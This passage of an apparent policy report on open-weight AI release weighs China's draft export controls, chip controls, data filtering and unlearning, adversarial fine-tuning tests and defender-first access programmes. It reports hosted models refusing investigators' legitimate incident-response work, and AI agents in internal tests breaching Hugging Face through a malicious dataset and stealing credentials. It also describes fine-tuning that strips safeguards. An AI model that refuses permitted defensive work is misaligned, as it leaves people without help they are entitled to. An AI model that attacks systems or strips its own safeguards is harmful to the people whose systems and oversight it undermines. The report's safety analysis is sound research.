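The administration backed away from the bans it was considering, at least temporarily, after the companies objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration's AI framework excluded open models and relied on voluntary cooperation with developers. The question of Chinese models remained unresolved, and in October the Chinese government proposed its own controls.

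### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) carries the official text. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. According to the law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the ministries want to ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

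The draft separates attack tools from dual-use ones. It would prohibit the export of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that finds software vulnerabilities would require only a licence. The biomedical part would prohibit the export of techniques for giving pathogens new abilities by altering their genes or growing them repeatedly in selected conditions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out these entries in English.

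For large models, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, the source code, the architecture and the methods for training the model or running it efficiently. The requirement would apply to any model that meets one of three tests:

1. Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
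3. It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety, training efficiency or volume of use.

According to estimates by Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites, no Chinese model released by 20 October had met the first test, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four had met the second, including Kimi K3. The two tests give such different results because of a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of its 896 specialised parts at a time. A common rule of thumb for training is

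$$C \approx 6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D$$

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of tokens in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active, as its name indicates. It would have to train on some 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all its parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. So the first test misses large, sparse models and the second catches them, although a developer could stay just under two trillion parameters on purpose.

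The third test is much vaguer. The draft doesn't name a ranking organisation, and rankings often disagree. A fairly weak model could qualify because many people use it.

Much depends on how the developer supplies the model. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson's explanation of several cases.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
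|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an API, an app or an online service | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, granted more or less automatically on filing |
| Runs it on cloud servers that it owns abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Installs it on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
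| Had already published it | Outside the controls |

The last row gives a company with a model above the thresholds a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk points out. The promised automatic licence is also untested. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute quoted by Shivam, says it is unclear what the licence would mean in practice. He expects the new requirements could delay or prevent Chinese companies from offering their best open models through global cloud providers.

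The ministries hadn't adopted these controls by the latest accounts. They took comments until 15 November, and the state newspaper Global Times then reported in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* that the consultation had ended. Akin still described the catalogue as a proposal on 20 November. But one part has been in force since 16 October. A company must register with the commerce ministry before it transfers or licenses a listed technology abroad, or sells control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and thinks the government wants the data before it decides what to license.

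### Shared caution or guarded assets

If the draft shows that restraint can spread between rivals, a developer in another country should lower its estimate of p. Some evidence supports that reading. The commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI-driven attack tools away from non-state groups, much the same reason Western developers give. The figure of 10²⁶ operations appeared in a 2023 US executive order and later in a California law, and the ministry says it drew on international practice. Tencent and Moonshot had also reportedly reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models.

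The rest of the draft looks more like an effort to protect valuable industries. The same announcement would control 12 methods for making solar cells, which nobody could use to attack a hospital. A model can meet the top-ten test through popularity or efficient training, neither of which makes it dangerous. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. In 2020 the government used it to cover algorithms when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The new registration duty would also cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed that purchase.

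China's AI proposals fall outside its legal system for dual-use goods. ITHome's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reports that the government used that system in November for certain legged robots, citing their military uses in reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The choice of a different law for AI models is consistent with the government wanting to control who owns and profits from them, though it isn't conclusive.

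The draft's treatment of open weights is stronger evidence. A government worried mainly about misuse would be strictest about publication, because it can't be reversed. The draft makes publishing a restricted model one of the easiest things to do, while installing it privately for a single foreign customer needs an ordinary licence. That makes sense if the aim is to stop foreigners from buying Chinese technology while Chinese companies keep the benefits of open release.

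So the draft mostly protects assets, with a narrower set of real misuse controls on malicious code and pathogens. Those controls still matter to developers elsewhere because they suggest that the Chinese government might cooperate on the most dangerous capabilities, even if it doesn't intend to stop the release of strong general models. If the ministry ever refuses to let a company publish weights because of what attackers could do with them, that refusal would be more informative than anything in the draft. It would mean that restraint had spread in a way that makes other countries' restrictions last longer.

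### Whether chip controls slow rivals or spur substitutes

A government that can't persuade a rival to withhold a model can try to stop the rival from building it. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Both steps came before the November 2026 controls on remote use. Amodei argues that China can't make enough advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

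The best evidence that the controls work is the size of Chinese training runs. Four years after the first controls, the largest known runs reached only a fifth of a threshold that American officials had chosen in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was chip embargoes, not money. The draft catalogue also offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that have their chips made abroad or build their own data centres overseas, which suggests that domestic factories and computing capacity can't yet meet demand. None of this shows how large Chinese runs would have been without controls, and Epoch AI can only estimate the size of the runs it knows about.

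Chinese models provide some of the evidence that better methods can substitute for computing power. A company short of chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one, and mixture-of-experts designs are a common way to do so. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. If that is right, it would reduce a fivefold shortage of computing power to a twofold one. But American laboratories improve their methods too, so the gap narrows only to the extent that Chinese methods improve faster. Distillation is another substitute for computing power, and Amodei himself says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier.

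Chinese companies are also preparing to use other chips. Part of Nvidia's advantage is software, because programmers have spent years writing fast low-level code for its products and would have to rewrite it for a competitor's. In one of Moonshot's tests, Kimi K3 wrote and improved such code for an Nvidia H200 and for a processor from another manufacturer, which Moonshot doesn't name. Late in development, an early version of the model did most of this work for Moonshot's own team. If that result holds up outside Moonshot's tests, AI is making it less work to switch from Nvidia. The result doesn't show that anyone can manufacture enough of the alternative chips, which is a harder problem.

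It is also hard to tell how much the controls contributed to China's push for its own chips. China started its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the 2022 restrictions, so its government already wanted independence from foreign suppliers. The controls probably made that goal more urgent, and they certainly gave Chinese chip designers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The draft catalogue now covers design technology for AI chips made at 14 nanometres or finer, and for some memory chips. This shows that the government considers the technology worth guarding, but not that it is as good as Nvidia's.

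Both effects seem real. For now the controls limit the largest models that Chinese companies can train, but the money and effort going into substitutes will weaken that limit over the years. As Toner argues, such controls are better at preserving a lead than at keeping a fixed capability out of reach.

Chip controls may even encourage the publication of weights. A developer with few chips can't serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but if it publishes the weights, those customers and their cloud providers supply the hardware. Nobody has shown that this is why Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes, and both have other good reasons to. But a government that wants fewer dangerous open-weight models should consider that a chip shortage may delay each Chinese model by some months and also make its developer more likely to publish the weights.

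## Consider releasing weights without the dangerous capability

When rivals are likely to publish strong models anyway, a developer that withholds its own loses users and may prevent little harm. Publishing a version without the dangerous capability would give hospitals and start-ups the weights and give attackers nothing new, provided the developer can separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones and people who download the model can't easily restore it. Training a model to refuse doesn't prevent easy restoration, because the ability stays in the weights. Researchers have therefore tried to keep it out of the weights, with more success in biology than in hacking.

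### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Filtering means removing documents on a dangerous subject from that collection before training starts, so that the model never learns the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model got unfiltered data. For the others, software searched every document for terms common in research on dangerous pathogens. The stricter filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, the milder filter used a small classifier to keep flagged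 documents that were harmless, so it removed only 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. The set was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance in unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. The burden of filtering falls on scientists who do legitimate work on those pathogens, because the model they get lacks the same knowledge.

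The missing knowledge was also hard to train into the filtered models. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge at all.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning tries to erase part of what a finished model has learned. For a developer who has already trained the model, it is much cheaper than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used a leading method called circuit breaking, which adds small sets of weights that scramble the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text, but not other text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, with similarly small effects on general ability.

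Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, much like what a company does when it adapts a model to its own documents, soon undid the safeguard. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. The usual explanation is that late training suppresses the model's abilities superficially without removing them.

Unlearning can still stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do. A filtered model could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a scientific abstract with the answer, but circuit breaking prevented this. None of the defences held when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the text can also read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single abstract,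 but less so when a model can work through hundreds of papers and combine their findings.

### What restoring the knowledge costs

Resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is less impressive if such a run is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one costs about $50 in rented computing and treats it as enough to restore the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but expect good training data to be the obstacle. The harmless stand-in data they used, together with its test questions, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues concede that their estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable data.

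Their own experiment was on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and help biologists predict what a mutation will do. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, and the family that includes influenza showed almost none. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance, for at most about $80 even at the largest size. Biologists routinely share sequences, so obtaining the missing data is less of an obstacle here than it is for models trained on text.

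Two other studies from 2026 are more encouraging. Both use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to learn enough about weapons to test. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the models' knowledge of related biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Filtering worked better on larger models, as Maiwald and colleagues also found with proteins.

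Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make a model's ignorance harder to reverse. They filtered the data and also, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The method also loses some ability on the text the developer wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved with model size. If the same multiplier applied to the $50 run, the computing would cost about $1,000, which would stop hardly anyone. But the attacker would also need about 6 billion tokens of specialised text, which could be a serious obstacle unless repeating a smaller collection worked as well.

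A developer may want one version of a model with the capability for vetted users and another without it for the public. Producing both by filtering the training data would mean training two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which confines each sensitive subject to its own module during a single training run. The developer can then delete the module before publishing the weights. The resulting models came close to those trained on filtered data.

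All these experiments used small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size. The cost per attacker is also misleading, because only one person has to restore the knowledge and repost the model, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed. Far fewer people would want to restore knowledge of pathogens, and Hugging Face could delete the result, so filtering probably does delay novices, though it would hardly delay a state laboratory.

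### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can find out how much its safeguards matter by attacking its own model before anyone else can. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training methods, the researchers made one version as capable as they could in biology and another as capable as they could in hacking. Both versions almost entirely stopped refusing requests.

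They compared these versions with o3, which was then a leading closed model from OpenAI. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
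| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting procedures that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
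| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for publishing the weights. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that an attacker could not bring the model up to the company's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because rival models were already close.

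This was a much better test than counting refusals in the version the public will download, but it wasn't quite the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out, and doing so might have raised the biology scores. On the other hand, they didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

The study also suggests that a model can learn a subject from half the usual amount of text. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. It hadn't done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two did about equally well on biology. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the strict filter removed every document it flagged. A developer that says it has "reduced" dangerous data should therefore also say by how much.

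### How the permitted level rises

OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk, and the answer depends on what other companies have already published. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best existing open-weight model on a 100-point test of dangerous knowledge. If companies publish four such models a year, the best open-weight score can rise by 24 points in two years, with every release following the rule. The baseline can't fall, because nobody can recall published weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say developers should consider absolute risk too.

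The comparison is still worth making, but a reviewer also needs a fixed ceiling, which OpenAI's first question supplied. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the company set that ceiling itself and applied it without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They want developers of these models to start safety evaluations at a lower capability level than developers of hosted models, who can still intervene after release.

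### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why their filtering worked when other researchers had failed to filter out toxic language durably. Knowledge of pathogens consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work the facts out. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can learn it from almost anywhere in its training data.

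Hacking draws on both specific facts and general skills. Details of a known flaw are precise facts, and a filter can remove them. But to find a new flaw, a model has to read code closely, notice what the programmer overlooked and try things until one works, and programmers pay for those same skills. If a developer filtered out everything useful for finding new flaws, its model couldn't write software.

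The gpt-oss study supports this. Extra training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved the model's scores, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Any developer that wants a model to do office work will try to fix those faults, which will probably also make the model better at hacking.

Filtering out cyber data also hurts defenders more. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, learn from much the same material as criminals. Investigators study an attacker's software by reverse engineering it, which means working out what it does without its source code. The closed models that Hugging Face tried in July blocked this task.

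### The Chinese models of autumn 2026

Moonshot has published the most useful figures so far on how filtering affects a large model's hacking ability. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data and kept general coding skills. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that this material was also in later stages of training, including the practice tasks the model learns from by trial and error. A developer that filters only web text would miss the material in those later stages.

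The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks completed, filtering doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19%. How much that hinders an attacker depends on whether the failures are random. If they are, an attacker who tried each task twice would succeed on about 96% of them, but if the model always fails at the same tasks, more attempts won't help. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability between the two models but didn't reverse it.

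Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could still publish weights with cyber capability up to the level of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict, and the limit would rise whenever those models improved.

Tencent went further with Hy4, which it released on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company trained the model on defensive work such as finding and repairing flaws, and excluded exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. Finding flaws is also the first step in an attack, so this training still covers part of what an attacker needs. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* says the company's own researchers found no significant concerns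 in the areas they tested. They also found that Hy4 has a good deal of biology knowledge but is weaker than some leading models at designing open-ended experiments. Tencent planned to publish the weights and technical documentation later.

Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba withheld the full weights of its latest Qwen model. This protects against fine-tuning in a way that filtering can't, but it also brings in paying customers, so it isn't clear evidence of caution.

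When the companies made their announcements, nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures, and Tencent's assurances rested on internal tests. The developer of another model, Beam, also excluded attack code and malware from its training data, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the model's hacking ability "competent but clearly bounded". That judgement at least rests on 50 challenges from an outside company, Irregular. But a score for the finished model can't show how much of the limit came from filtering and how much from the model's general ability.

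British and American government testers have already measured Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro is a good candidate for a proper check. They could give it the same tests, fine-tune it on hacking exercises as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, and test it again. If a few hundred dollars of training restored the lost ability, a reviewer should treat the published weights as capable of the unfiltered model's 90.5% score.

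## Consider giving defenders the capability first

If a developer removes hacking ability from a model before publishing it, people who repair software can't use that ability either. The developer can still help them through defender-first access, which means giving selected defenders the full capability either before the public or instead of it. With luck, they will repair the most important systems before attackers have something comparable.

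### The precedent in software security

Security researchers already give defenders a head start on individual software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and keeps the details secret while the maker prepares a patch. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May report on its own defender-first programme, the finder by convention publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes sooner. The delay after the patch gives users time to install it.

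Arora, Telang and Xu, whom Commey cites, worked out how long the finder of a flaw should wait before publishing it to do the most good for society as a whole. Publishing too early tells attackers about the flaw while every user is still exposed. If the finder waits too long, somebody else may discover and exploit it. A long delay also reduces the pressure on the maker to fix the flaw, since the maker bears only part of the losses when criminals break into its customers' systems.

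Commey points out that a head start with an AI model has the same structure. The risk that attackers find a substitute for the model corresponds to the risk that someone else rediscovers the flaw, and the selected defenders' work corresponds to the maker's patch. But an ordinary disclosure involves one flaw and one maker, while a strong model can find thousands of flaws in hundreds of products, and its public release would expose all the unrepaired ones on the same day.

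### The chance of finishing in time

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public:

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here μ (mu) is the rate at which the selected defenders put their protection in place, so they take 1/μ years on average. The attacker finds substitutes at rate λ, as in Commey's earlier results, and τ (tau) is the length of the head start in years.

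The formula comes from multiplying the chance that defenders finish around time t, which is proportional to μe^(−μt), by e^(−λt), the chance that the attacker still has no substitute at that time, and integrating from 0 to τ. The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before the attacker has a substitute if the public release never came. The part in brackets is the chance that defenders finish or the attacker gets a substitute before the release.

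| Defenders' rate μ (average time) | Attackers' rate λ (average time) | Half a year | One year | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (5 months) | 0.95 (13 months) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 (5 months) | 4 (3 months) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 (2 years) | 0.95 (13 months) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 (2 years) | 4 (3 months) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With Commey's baseline rates (top row), six months of early access gives defenders a 60% chance. In the bottom row, a full year gives them only 11%, and keeping the model private forever would hardly help, because the attacker nearly always finishes first. Faster repairs can also help more than a longer head start. In the third row, doubling the head start from six months to a year raises the chance from 18% to 26%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 32%.

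All these rates are assumptions. The formula also describes a single representative deployment, and Commey says his model leaves out patches that don't work, defenders who finish at different times, and leaks from the selected recipients.

A leak is one more route to a substitute, so its rate adds to λ. Suppose each recipient lets an attacker in at a rate of 0.005 per year, roughly a one-in-200 chance each year. Fifty recipients would then add 0.25 to λ, and 200 would add 1. With the top row's rates and a six-month head start, the defenders' chance would fall from 0.60 to 0.57 with 50 recipients and to 0.50 with 200. These estimates may be too pessimistic for a hosted model, since the developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

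### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as outside partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

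Most of these recipients make software that others depend on. Starting with them is sensible because a repair to a widely used product can protect a hospital that has never heard of the programme. But the hospital still has to install the repair, and Microsoft and Cisco cannot find the mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network.

Anthropic widened access in stages. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the project was adding about 150 organisations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access. On 21 August Anthropic made a successor model, Mythos 5, available in its security product, as it announced in *Bringing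 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing members are moving into one of those levels.

The model found a flaw that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It found another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version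 with Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and Anthropic benefits if people think its model is powerful. The partners' repairs are also harder to count than their discoveries. Anthropic's May report gives examples, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, but no total.

Much more detail is available on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and six outside security firms check some of the results. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard.

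| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The main problem is a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, not false alarms, since the firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws (14%), and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the 90-day period had only just begun. The two percentages cover different mixes of severity, but they show no sign that maintainers are catching up.

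Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched. Companies that own their code move faster. In three weeks, customers used Anthropic's security product and a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software.

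The dashboard gives a very rough estimate of μ for open-source maintainers. If Anthropic sent its reports at an even pace from the launch to 2 November, the average report was about three and a half months old, and a 12% patch rate over that time means μ is a little under 0.5 a year. That is the slow rate in Commey's pessimistic case. At that rate, and with his baseline rate for attackers, a six-month head start gives any one flaw about an 18% chance of a timely patch. The true rate may be higher, because Anthropic thinks it misses patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But Anthropic also counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, which may be long before users install it.

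Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, found the low number of patches suspicious and complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that an earlier update of the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's own ledger of findings showed 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also acknowledges that three totals fell between October and November, mainly because Anthropic had counted many duplicates.

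The ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full report. When it later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text. Once Anthropic has sent a report to the maintainer, the ledger also shows how severe Claude judged the flaw to be and, if an outside firm reviewed it, that firm's rating. But the public can't check those ratings until the details come out.

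Anthropic's May report also doesn't discuss whether anyone outside the programme gained access to the model. The omission isn't evidence that no one did, and a reviewer should ask the company directly, because each expansion of the programme gives an intruder more accounts to steal.

Anthropic has put more money into the programme, but perhaps not where the shortage is. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, provided as credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help a maintainer draft patches, but they don't pay for the hours needed to check a patch and release it safely. The $4 million in donations might have paid for those hours, but it is a small sum for software that much of the internet runs on.

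### OpenAI's restriction and Gold Eagle

OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 in June, when it let the US government approve each customer, but the aim wasn't to give defenders time. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted the model held back until OpenAI could give assurances about its cyber safeguards. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol publicly in July. A short list of approved customers gives defenders a head start only if somebody chooses those customers for the systems they protect and follows up on what they repair.

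The US government has also tried to help with the repairs. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run jointly with private companies. According to Commey, it receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies them, ranks them by urgency and sends them to the government bodies and infrastructure operators that need to act. Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking reports by then, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

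When several teams run similar models over the same program, they report the same flaws, and an overstretched maintainer has to read every report. A clearinghouse like Gold Eagle could save a good deal of work by merging the duplicates into one report. It can't write the patch, however, so evaluators should compare repair times before and after its involvement rather than count the reports it handles.

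### When hosted models refused to help

In July 2026 Hugging Face found that access to leading models was little use to a defender during an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked the company from 9 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes data. They then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI monitoring detected the activity and triggered an alert.

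The investigators wanted AI to reconstruct the order of the attack from the recorded events, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. To do that, they had to give the model genuine attack commands, code that exploits flaws, and traces of the servers that controlled the attack. They tried leading hosted models first, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

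Hugging Face didn't name the models at first, but its fuller report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). So the investigators switched to GLM 5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open-source models are the fastest way to give them to everyone. His company makes its money from open models. David Sacks said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle freely. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own written account. It said the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted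 models and advised defenders to have a tested model of their own ready before an attack.

The written account is more convincing. The case is good evidence that a hosted safeguard can block urgent, legitimate work, and that a copy of a model on the defender's own machines can be a useful backup. But it is one incident, and as Commey notes, nobody ran a matched comparison, so it can't show how often such refusals happen or how much better GLM 5.2 did than another model would have. It also doesn't show that published weights would have prevented the attack. Ordinary customer access wasn't the cause either, because the attacking agents were running in OpenAI's internal tests with reduced safeguards.

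The choice of model also weakens Sacks' conclusion. GLM 5.2 was some months behind the leading closed models but was good enough to read the logs, so publishing the weights of the strongest models would have added little here. The investigators needed an adequate model that would not refuse to process the evidence, and they were lucky that Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 only about a month earlier.

Commey suggests two ways to prepare. A hospital or power company could keep an approved model on its own machines, without the developer having to publish it. Or the provider of a hosted model could offer an emergency mode to responders it has already identified. The provider would approve access for one case at a time, keep the work in an isolated space, record everything in logs that nobody can secretly alter, and review the case afterwards. The first option works even if the internet connection or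 the provider fails, but every private copy of the weights is another copy that could be stolen. The second avoids that problem, but it needs strong protection against criminals who steal a responder's login and declare an emergency.

### Measures that fit the time available

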